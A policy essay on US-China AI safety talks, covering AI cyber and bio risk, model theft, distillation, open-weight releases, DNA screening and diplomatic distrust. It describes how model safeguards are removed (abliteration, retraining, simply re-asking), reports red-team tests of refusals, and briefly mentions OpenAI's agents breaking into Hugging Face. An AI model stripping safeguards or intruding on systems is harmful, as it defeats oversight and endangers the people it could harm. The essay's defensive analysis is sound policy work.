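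The absence of a biological attack using AI is weak evidence about whether AI has raised the risk. Very few groups have tried to use biological weapons, so years could pass without an attack even if the risk had multiplied. Cyberattacks happen every day, so researchers have much more to study, but they still struggle to separate the effect of AI from other causes. The number of recorded attacks can rise because criminals have better tools or because victims detect more of them.

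Governments deciding what to discuss have firmer evidence about cyber weapons than about biological ones. The cyber results already indicate that more people can break into poorly defended systems with AI, and real cases are consistent with this. The biological results support a narrower claim, that models have made the necessary knowledge easier to obtain but most of the physical obstacles remain. Officials could reasonably give biological weapons equal attention because a contagious disease could do far more harm, but they would be acting more on the size of the danger than on evidence that it is close.

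### What Chinese institutions say

Chinese assessments have reached similar conclusions. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation close to the Chinese authorities, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) in November. Researchers from Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led it with a co-lead from the University of Cambridge, and staff of Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and several Chinese security companies contributed.

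The writers divide AI risks into five groups and judge the evidence for each and its severity. They place cyberattacks and fraud under misuse and crime, where they find strong evidence and harm that is already substantial. They place the spread of dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, partly under catastrophic risks. For these they find "limited real-world exposure" and evidence mostly from tests and expert opinion, but the consequences could be severe. They also cite a statement by an international group of scientists, who met in London in April 2026 and warned that AI is reducing the expertise needed to misuse biology.

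For dangers that could spread widely and be hard to reverse, a World Internet Conference report recommends that developers test models for dangerous capabilities before deploying them, and strengthen safeguards or postpone deployment if necessary. Several American developers have made similar commitments. The report does not consider military uses and states that it represents no country's position, so it cannot show what Chinese officials would accept in talks.

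China's national cybersecurity standards committee had already warned in September 2024 that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, produce and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and could find and exploit software flaws automatically. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, published tests of Chinese and American models. The lab set a lower threshold for concern and a higher one for unacceptable danger. No model crossed the lower threshold for cyberattacks, but the researchers could not rule out that most had crossed it for biological and chemical risks. The cyber result is probably out of date, since the tests predate Mythos by nine months.

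Chinese and Western experts' conclusions rest partly on the same evidence. For cyberattacks, the World Internet Conference relies heavily on the British tests of Mythos, OpenAI's system card and the *International AI Safety Report*, so its assessment adds little new evidence of the danger. It does show that prominent Chinese researchers and companies accept the existing evidence, so the two governments' experts could begin with the results and spend less time arguing over whether the problem exists.

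## How capable models spread, and what two governments could do about it

A terrorist or criminal group can use a frontier model without training one itself. It can misuse a model that a company runs online, steal a model's weights, or download an open-weight model and remove the safeguards. It can also benefit from distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities, if the developer that makes the copy publishes it. Nobody can recall weights that others have already downloaded, so closing a suspected customer's account only works for models that a company runs online.

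### Closed models: misuse, theft and distillation

A company that runs a model on its own computers can inspect requests, refuse them and ban users. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is a national security strategy for AI by a safety researcher, a former head of Google and the then head of the data company Scale AI. It recommends several layers of safeguards. Developers train the model to decline dangerous requests, filters check both the question and the answer, and a further mechanism interrupts the model when its internal activity resembles work on weapons. If three layers each miss 10 per cent of dangerous requests, and their mistakes are independent, only one dangerous request in 1,000 gets through. The layers would be much less useful against a trick that defeats all three at once. The strategy reports that some systems withstood tens of thousands of attempts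 before one succeeded. However, most of the novices in the 2025 trial on computer-based biology tasks had little trouble getting sensitive answers.

Stricter safeguards also block legitimate users, since virologists and security engineers ask many of the same questions as attackers. A company can reduce this problem by checking who a researcher is and why they need the information, then giving them fuller access than an anonymous user gets. These checks take time and require customers to give up some privacy, and someone with a stolen identity may still pass.

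Governments can restrict a hosted model too, as the United States did in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with filters for sensitive cyber and biology questions. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop giving foreigners access to either model. According to Fortune (2026), the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, and the company suspended access. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the government later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. The order may have kept out some attackers, but it also shut out many people with no harmful purpose.

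Someone who steals a model can use it without the company's monitoring. The developer can prevent theft by limiting which employees can reach the weights and watching for insiders who might leak them, while governments can test its defences and share intelligence about hackers. Hendrycks and colleagues want enough security to stop a well-funded terrorist organisation, or an employee who believes everyone should have the weights. They consider protection against the most capable states implausible. Such protection could take years, and companies would have to isolate their staff and exclude many foreign researchers, even though Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. A state that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret, but criminals could then steal it from either the state or the company.

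A developer can distill a stronger model without breaking into another company's systems. It sends the model large numbers of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but the dispute is about competitors who do it without permission. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Fable to help make its open-weight model Kimi K3, according to Chen of Reuters.

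The American complaint is about both commerce and safety. A competitor that distils a model gets some of the results of expensive research for much less money. The filters around a closed model are separate software, so the copy does not come with them, and if the copy is open-weight, abilities that one company was guarding become available to everyone. The accusation against Moonshot does not establish how much of K3's ability came from Fable. *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, an article in The Decoder, suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did badly on the hardest cyber tasks. One possible reason is that a filtered model refuses to give the answers a copier would need. If so, distillation would spread dangerous skills less well than ordinary ones.

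The developer of the original model can limit bulk use and look for accounts with suspicious patterns of questions. But heavy commercial customers can show similar patterns, and resellers can hide who is asking. Only the Chinese government can enforce a prohibition on companies in China, and it has little incentive to protect American companies' lead. American developers are also in a weak position to complain, because they trained their own models on a great deal of other people's writing without asking. The two governments could still agree that anyone who distils a model should test the copy for dangerous abilities, even if they leave the question of ownership unresolved.

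### Open-weight models and their safeguards

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists the controls that a developer permanently loses when it publishes a model's weights. It can no longer monitor all use, ban users, improve the safeguards on existing copies or withdraw the model. Only the model's trained refusals remain, and users can often undo those easily. Abliteration finds and suppresses the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal. Users can also retrain the model on examples in which it complies. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, UK AISI's testers needed only to ask again.

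The developer, or a government with authority over it, therefore has to act before publication. Withholding the weights would deprive users of a model they could run on their own machines without sending data to its developer, adapt to their work, and rely on not to change or disappear. Safety researchers also need weights for some experiments. A less restrictive option is to publish the weights but leave dangerous biological texts out of the training data. However, a determined user with the right material could teach the model some of what was left out, and the method suits cybersecurity poorly because defenders need the same skills as attackers.

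A group that downloads a model's weights still needs computers to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte per parameter, it would fill about 20 high-end chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. Most small groups don't own such equipment, but they can rent it. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attempt with an older closed model from Anthropic cost $85.

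### How far open-weight models are behind

Across many tasks, the best open-weight models of early 2026 were about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. UK AISI measured four to seven months in July, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports six to seven months in October, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are more robust than open ones with similar scores, so the real gap may be somewhat larger.

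The gap gives defenders time to use the best closed models before attackers can download something comparable. But a model can be dangerous without being at the frontier. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

British and American officials tested Kimi K3 together in July, before Moonshot published the weights. On the 32-step simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Given 41 known flaws in a browser component, the leading models wrote exploits that could run any code on the target for about 20 of them, while K3 did so for none.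 But K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, about three months after the first version of Mythos had done so in three of ten. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody gives it access.

### What safety evaluations of Chinese models found

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations in these tests. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests. When the testers gave it ten exploit-writing tasks without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than American ones. Published tricks for getting around refusals worked poorly and often made its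 answers less detailed.

MacCarthy cites an assessment of Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, which similarly found that K2.5 was less reliable than American models at refusing requests to make biological weapons.

These results are good evidence that the tested Chinese models had weaker safeguards than the leading American services, but less so about national attitudes to safety. CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers, without any filters Z.ai may use. That is a fair comparison for an attacker choosing between a hosted American model and a downloaded Chinese one, but an American open-weight model would also lose its filters when downloaded. The biology test scored how willing and detailed the answers were, without checking whether they were correct. CAISI also did not test copies with the refusals removed, so the model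 is at least as easy to misuse as these results suggest.

### Why restraint by one country achieves little

If several developers can publish a dangerous model, the most careful of them cannot keep it out of circulation. Let *a* be the chance that American developers make such a model freely available over some period, and *b* the chance that Chinese developers do. If these events are independent, the chance that at least one group releases such a model is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

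Suppose *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.6. The combined chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.64. If American developers stop completely, it falls only to 0.60. If the chance is 0.1 for each country, the combined chance falls to 0.19.

All of the improvement in the last case comes from China, because the American figure was already 0.1. An agreement on these terms would require a great deal from Chinese developers and almost nothing new from American ones, so Beijing would probably want something in return. If the figures were reversed, Washington would be making the concession.

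The result is weaker when developers in other countries are included. France's Mistral, for example, has published the weights of many of its models. The table adds a third group of developers whose behaviour the agreement does not change.

| Chance of release from third countries | No change | US developers stop | US and China both at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
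| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

If the chance of a release from a third country is 0.3, the agreement still reduces the overall risk by about 0.32. If that chance is 0.6, the reduction is 0.18. A bilateral agreement is therefore most useful while few other developers can build such models. It would mainly delay a release. If these chances apply each year and stay constant, the agreement lengthens the average wait for a release from about 1.6 years to 5.3 when counting only the two countries, but from 1.3 to 2.3 when third countries add a chance of 0.3.

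The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Developers in other countries often build on American or Chinese open-weight models, so restraint by the US and China would slow them as well. Chinese developers can also distill American models, so guarding an American service better might make a dangerous Chinese release less likely. But if a Chinese company would have published a comparable model anyway in every case where an American one did, American restraint would achieve nothing.

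The Chinese figure could fall without any agreement. According to Hwang, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) kept some new models closed in 2026 to charge for access, although Z.ai still published GLM-5.2 that June. Interconnects predicts that Chinese open-weight developers will face funding difficulties first, which could lead more of them to keep models closed.

### China's case for open models

Chinese developers have good reasons to publish weights. Stanford HAI notes that their models attract users around the world, including in the United States, and users can keep running the models whatever happens between the two governments. The American order on Fable and Mythos strengthened the case for open weights, since customers abroad lost a service overnight. China also presents openness as help for poorer countries that cannot build frontier models.

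Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into the company in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. The case for using open models in defence is particularly strong in China. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Project Glasswing included no Chinese institutions and that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

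American policy makes it hard for Washington to object to open weights in general. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 praised open models for their "geostrategic value". MacCarthy and Schonander therefore advise against using the talks to press China to give up open models, which Beijing would see as an attempt to hold back its industry. They would accept joint technical work on making open models safer. Their advice is sound for most models but less convincing for the few that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, because the usual benefits of openness do not depend on publishing those.

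### The analogy with nuclear materials

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree not to release the weights of models with the abilities of an expert virologist, and they compare this limit with the treaty against biological weapons. The limit is part of a nonproliferation plan with three goals: controlling advanced chips, protecting weights and research secrets, and putting safeguards on models that the public can use. They do not expect any single measure to work perfectly, and see the plan as a way to give governments time to protect infrastructure and stockpile medical equipment.

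Hendrycks and colleagues borrow most from nuclear policy in their section on chips. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium and know where each one is. Sellers would need licences that name the buyer, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras there would confirm that the chips had not been moved. A chip could estimate its location from the time signals take to reach it from known points, and it could stop working if it was not regularly reauthorised. Officials would also verify the disposal of old chips.

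The argument for doing this with a rival draws on a precedent from the end of the Cold War. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure Russian nuclear and chemical materials because theft by a third party would have endangered both countries. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that if the United States guards its chips as carefully as fissile material, China may do the same.

The analogy fits the two governments' shared motive well, but it fits the technology less well. The clearest difference is that weights are information. Stealing uranium leaves the owner with less of it, which an inventory can reveal, but a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this when they compare published weights to a bioweapons "cookbook", which nobody can take out of circulation.

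Controls on chips do more to stop a group from training a frontier model than from running one, because training takes tens of thousands of chips and running K3 takes about 20. The number needed to run a model of a given ability also keeps falling. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency has long counted about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for one weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues stress how closely computing power tracks a model's abilities. That is a good reason to watch who trains the largest models, but it does not help much once someone has published the weights.

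The two cases also differ politically, because the United States helped Russia keep its own material safe but uses chip controls to keep advanced chips away from China. Even the smuggling example in *Superintelligence Strategy* is a facility in Singapore that sends chips to China, with no terrorist involved. Chinese officials have little reason to accept location tracking as protection against terrorists if Washington would use the same system to enforce those controls.

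The proposed limit, set at the level of expert virologists, also needs a better definition. In 2025, scores on written tests predicted laboratory success poorly. A limit based on those scores might cover models that are already public, while one based on proven help in a laboratory might take effect too late. Officials would need tests that fall between the two.

### Tests before release

Shared tests could help the two governments define such a limit. In August, a blog affiliated with China's state broadcaster called for a "scientific definition" of model safety and objected to one imposed by a single country or company, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. Test methods that both countries helped develop would address that objection better than a verdict from CAISI. Testers should examine an open-weight model with its refusals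 removed, since an attacker would use it that way.

Bessent wants the talks to keep powerful models from non-state actors, but current American rules do little about open weights. The executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary cybersecurity reviews before release, and Chen reported in September that the government had not published their criteria. The Next Web says the reviews reportedly leave out open-source models. China has required security assessments of public chatbots since 2023, but the assessments deal mainly with prohibited content.

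China went further in October 2026 by proposing export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers top-ranked foundation models and advanced agents, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). It would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and restrict exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. In Xie and Huang's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson warned of the harm if non-state actors obtained such technology. The spokesperson also said China wanted to work with other countries against the proliferation of AI technology, a concern close to the American one.

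The draft would still allow most open-weight releases. Xie and Huang report that open-source exports would get near-automatic licences and that technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Online access to Chinese models would also fall outside the controls. Companies had to register some transfers immediately, while a public consultation ran until 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. In *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, Stan (2026) reports that an account linked to the state broadcaster said companies could carry on "as usual".

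Even so, the Chinese government would have a procedure it could tighten for particular models. It is hard to say whether a general model that can write malicious code counts as the prohibited technology. AsiaOne also reports that by July officials had talked with large technology companies about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, so stricter rules are conceivable.

### Safeguards, security and customer checks

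A delay before publication would be the simplest safeguard for open weights. Moonshot offered K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which left outsiders 11 days to test it. A delay of a few months would give defenders time to use the hosted version to find and repair flaws. The developer would lose some users to faster competitors, so companies would be more willing to wait if their rivals in the other country did too.

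Developers can use licences to impose some duties on companies that host their open models for others. K3's licence already requires large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to TechInformed, and such agreements could also require filters and customer checks. A criminal who runs the model privately would ignore the licence. Companies that rent out chips could check their customers too. That would cover groups without their own hardware, but only until smaller models became as capable.

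Each government can improve the security of closed weights without the other's help. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control and exempted open ones, but the Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Neither government is likely to discuss its defences in detail, but talks could cover general standards, such as limits on how many employees can access the weights, or warnings about criminals trying to sell stolen models.

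### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Some biological attacks would require DNA that a group cannot easily make itself. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can therefore refuse an order regardless of which AI model the customer used. They compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Most orders raise no concern. The main burdens are software, trained staff to examine doubtful cases, and delays for some researchers. Suppliers also have to update their software as AI design tools improve.

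American rules on DNA screening have relied on research funding. A White House framework from 2024 told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. His AI Action Plan that July kept the funding condition and suggested that suppliers share information about suspicious customers. A funding condition does not cover private buyers without federal money. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, regulates research on dangerous pathogens but does not specifically require DNA suppliers to screen orders. Some large suppliers that operate in both countries already screen orders voluntarily through an industry consortium.

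The reasoning about model releases also applies here, because a customer refused by one supplier can look for another that does not screen. The two governments could require the same minimum checks at home, agree on a common list of dangerous sequences, and arrange for suppliers to warn each other about refused orders. Screening is probably the easiest of these measures to agree on, because it would not slow either country's AI companies or reveal what their models can do, but it would not address cyberattacks.

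## Why each government distrusts the other's proposals

Officials in each country judge a proposal partly by what else the other government is doing, so they might question the motives behind even one that would burden neither country much, such as screening DNA orders. Since 2023 the United States has asked China to discuss AI safety while tightening its limits on chip exports, and Chinese officials have often responded to questions about safety by complaining about those limits.

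### How Chinese officials read American proposals

The United States limited China's access to chips before the talks began. According to Asia Times, in 2019 it stopped the Dutch company ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. It banned exports of high-end Nvidia chips in October 2022 and extended the restrictions on machines in October 2023. The next month, Biden and Xi agreed to discuss AI. American officials regarded the talks and the controls as separate policies, but a Chinese official could easily see them as a single plan to slow China's developers and then persuade them to accept limits. Sullivan, who defended both policies, acknowledged in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Beijing suspects a trap.

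A limit that applies equally to both countries can still favour the leader. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) puts China's computing power at about one-seventh of America's. Suppose, for illustration, that without a limit China's would double each year while America's grew by half. After two years the American advantage would shrink from seven times to about four, but a two-year freeze on both would keep it at seven. A freeze favours the leader in this way whenever the country behind would otherwise grow faster.

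On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in AI development. He also wanted to block sales of chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on chip smuggling. Chinese state media denounced the slowdown as a ploy to delay China. Amodei spoke only for his company, and Trump rejected his idea, but he had combined a slowdown with technology restrictions, which Chinese officials already suspected were parts of the same policy.

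The suspicion also appears in official and semi-official statements. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another way to contain the country's technology. In July Xi said that AI must stay under human control, but he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Bessent, who leads the American side of the new dialogue, told a New York audience in June, "The biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us." *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that he put that risk above safety and job losses.

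Some American actions don't fit the view that the United States uses AI safety rules to contain China. Early in 2026 the Trump administration allowed sales to China of advanced AI chips that it had banned, according to Third Way's *Will Trump Give Away the Farm in Beijing*. *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026) reports that in September Trump told the United Nations that America would encourage AI, "not rein it in". A president with so little interest in safety rules seems unlikely to be using them to contain a rival, though Chinese officials could equally conclude that he wanted restraint only from others.

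### How American officials read Chinese interest in talks

Many American officials expect China to use talks to seek relief from export controls. China has often made easier access to chips a condition for discussing AI. An adviser to the Chinese government said in September 2026 that this might be changing, because Chinese developers had released impressive models without that access. But the chip sales allowed earlier in the year gave Beijing a reason to keep asking. Liu writes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* that China could similarly use the Board of Investment, which the two presidents announced in May, to press for looser investment rules in exchange for purchases.

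American officials also worry about espionage, and allege that China sends spies to unofficial talks. Outsiders can hardly test that allegation. Unofficial talks influence governments only if participants report back, and a well-informed participant may look much like an intelligence officer.

Another worry is that talks will delay action. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, reports the view that long negotiations suit a government that wants nothing to change. An administration that hopes for a successful meeting may postpone a sanction for fear of spoiling it. Xiao, the Tsinghua researcher, recommends something similar when she advises governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Her advice is diplomatically sensible, but it is also what an American who suspected China of stalling would expect a Chinese researcher to recommend.

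The two governments can also mean different things by the same words. Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, but Kimmel warns that such terms may refer to protecting users or to protecting China's technology industry from foreign threats. Liu found the same problem with "strategic stability", a phrase both governments used after the May summit. American officials used it to mean keeping competition manageable, while the Chinese foreign minister included respect for China's "core interests", among them Taiwan.

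### How defensive acts confirm suspicion

Several defensive acts came at or near a moment of apparent cooperation, and most drew a response within days.

| Date | Act | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | On the day of the Geneva talks, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese chips and electric cars | China promised countermeasures |
| 2 December 2024 | Sixteen days after the Lima statement, the US restricted sales of advanced memory chips and blacklisted 140 organisations | The next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US |
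| 29 September 2025 | The US extended its export blacklist to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies | On 9 October China announced broad controls on rare earths |
| Summer 2026 | Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies after the release of Kimi K3 | China's commerce ministry accused the US of double standards |
| 8 September 2026 | US agencies accused six Chinese companies of malicious distillation | China called the accusation groundless and threatened retaliation if the US penalised its developers |

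The two governments suspended the autumn 2025 measures after Trump and Xi met in Busan. Xiao describes the exchanges of summer 2026. Lim and Kok (2026) report the September accusation in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The accusation came less than two weeks before Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng to discuss AI.

Chinese institutions take defensive steps too. In 2026 a national database of software flaws reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba told its staff to stop using the product. Meanwhile, the US government was restricting Chinese humanoid robots and power equipment on security grounds and considering extra reviews of Chinese models. Officials in either country could describe their own measures as ordinary caution and the other country's as protectionism.

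How much such an act should change anyone's mind depends on how likely they think a sincere government would be to do it. Suppose a Chinese analyst puts the chance that Washington really wants safety talks at 50 per cent, and assumes that an insincere government would always tighten chip controls. If the analyst thinks a sincere government would tighten them 80 per cent of the time, new controls should lower the estimate only to 44 per cent. If the analyst thinks it would do so 20 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall to 17 per cent. These numbers are invented, but two reasonable people could draw different conclusions from the same controls in this way. By the same reasoning, a government can probably best show good faith by doing things that an insincere one rarely would, such as privately warning its rival about a flaw in software that the rival's banks use.

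### What went wrong in Geneva

About nine officials from each country talked for seven hours at a Geneva hotel in May 2024, according to The Japan Times (2024). Little followed, and the usual explanation is that the two sides wanted to discuss different things. Singer writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy officials who wanted the export controls lifted. Four people who attended said the Chinese side dismissed the danger of runaway AI and turned to the export controls, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*.

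The lists of participants only partly fit this account, because China also sent people from its technical agencies and, according to Asia Society, generalists staffed the American side. The teams may have differed more in their instructions than in their expertise. Seth Center, who co-led the American team, said China's "heavily 'scripted' approach to diplomacy" did not suit a subject as new and fluid as AI. A specialist who is allowed only to repeat prepared points adds little. The Chinese team also had only about nine people from six organisations, so no agency can have sent many specialists.

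Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, offers another explanation in Townhall (2026), arguing that the Geneva meeting produced nothing because the United States had no leverage. If he is right, better-matched delegations would have changed little. Bessent similarly says that China agreed to talk in 2026 because America was ahead. But China has long resisted negotiating in fields where it considers itself behind, which would explain why it became more willing as its models improved. The Institute for Peace and Diplomacy (2026) likewise expects a narrower gap to put pressure on both governments, because misjudging the other's red lines would be dangerous for either. One failed meeting and one resumption are too little evidence to tell which explanation is correct.

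MacCarthy and Schonander repeat a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's highest committee, to the talks. They recommend that the United States match any senior political figure with one of its own and send technical experts from the relevant agencies. American officials wanted a working group whose members had both technical knowledge and authority to negotiate. That is hard to arrange in either country because, as Xiao notes, much of the knowledge is in companies and universities while the authority is in government. In China, authority is also divided among several agencies. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University thinks the Communist Party might create a "leading group", a committee that centralises decisions across agencies.

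R Street objects that the Trump administration is repeating China's mistake by putting its Treasury secretary in charge of talks about a technical subject. The objection is fair for biological weapons and model testing, but less so for financial stability, where Treasury has the expertise and the AI agencies do not. Covering both of Sullivan's subjects well would require separate working groups rather than a single delegation, and both governments would have to give those groups the same instructions about what to discuss.

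### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

The best-known precedent for a US-China promise about digital technology dates from September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage, so hackers could steal the plans of a fighter aircraft for China's air force without breaking the promise, but not for a Chinese aircraft manufacturer. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither government trusted the other to judge intent.

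The available counts nevertheless show a large fall in Chinese intrusions around that time. The American security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests. It recorded more than 60 network break-ins by these groups in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. But another company, CrowdStrike, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies in the three weeks after the agreement. By late 2018, a senior National Security Agency official had said publicly that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits.

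Analysts disagree about the cause of the fall because it began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made their promise. American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, and in August 2015 the press reported that Obama was preparing sanctions. Some analysts credit this pressure for the fall and see the agreement as another result of it. Others point to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and his campaign against corruption, which made it riskier for military hackers to sell stolen secrets on the side. Some of the fall may also reflect undetected break-ins, since a security company can count only those it detects, and work appears to have moved from military units to more careful hackers employed by the civilian intelligence service.

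The later increase is also hard to explain. It coincided with the start of the trade war, when China had less to gain from keeping American goodwill, but China had also largely finished reorganising its hacking units by then. CNAS (2026) describes China's record of compliance as poor and concludes that Washington should be vigilant, though it still favours diplomacy. The counts don't prove it, but they are consistent with a more specific lesson, that a promise backed by a credible threat may change behaviour for a year or two and then lose its effect as the threat fades.

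Brookings' *Why should America negotiate with China* lists two other broken promises that analysts and Trump administration officials often raise. In 2015, Xi pledged not to militarise China's outposts in the South China Sea. In the 2020 trade deal, China agreed to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services than in 2017, but it fell well short. The pandemic reduced some of those purchases, especially in travel.

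In a more recent dispute, distrust may itself have led to a broken promise. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding 2026), by an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, counts slow soybean purchases among growing evidence that China is not keeping its commitments from the May summit. It also mentions reports that a Boeing order was collapsing because China feared relying on maintenance that the United States could later cut off. If those reports are right, fear of American controls kept China from doing what it had promised, which gave American critics another reason to doubt its word.

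### Calls that China left unanswered

In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart on the two militaries' crisis line. According to Kimmel, the Chinese military did not connect the call. China's defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. That June, the new Chinese defence minister, Li Shangfu, declined to meet Austin in Singapore while American sanctions on him remained in force. Lim and Kok describe a similar failure in 1999, when American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade.

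Chinese leaders refused to talk by telephone in 2023 as a protest, although the line worked. They have also long objected to military hotlines on the grounds that American forces may take more risks near China if they think a call can keep an accident from escalating. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change. Military contacts resumed only after the Woodside summit, with a call between the two countries' top generals in December 2023, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*.

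An AI incident started by criminals would give China less to protest about. But in the first hours, both governments might be unable to tell whether criminals, a malfunction or the other government had caused it. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, thinks named contacts and agreed categories of incident would be most useful at that stage. In his view, these require governments only to admit that they share some weaknesses, not to trust each other first.

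### The case against holding talks

In May 2026 Aalok Mehta of the Washington think tank CSIS saw "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on AI governance. Senator Blumenthal came close to opposing any channel, while McGuire and Harding would accept talks but expect very little from them. Together, their arguments make a strong case against taking part.

On this view, talks would probably achieve little. McGuire expects Beijing not to negotiate in good faith, and Harding doubts that rules nobody can enforce or verify will constrain it. The drawbacks are more certain. Chinese officials would learn what worries Americans most, and American officials might hold back sanctions or controls to protect the dialogue. Harding warns that such stability would serve Beijing if it restrained American responses while Chinese pressure continued. The public might also believe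 that the governments had dealt with a danger when they had only discussed it. This argument holds even if Chinese officials are not unusually dishonest, as long as they pursue their interests patiently.

Supporters reply that most of these drawbacks come from negotiating, and governments can talk without negotiating. If export controls stay off the agenda, as both McGuire and MacCarthy and Schonander recommend, they cannot be traded away. CNAS adds that diplomats can use a meeting to warn a rival how their government would respond to a particular act, which helps deterrence. Much of what experts would exchange also does not depend on trust. If Chinese engineers report a flaw in a piece of software, American engineers can check it themselves, but they could not check a promise that China has no secret weapons programme. Sheehan's proposal for safety work in parallel relies on information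 that the other side can check.

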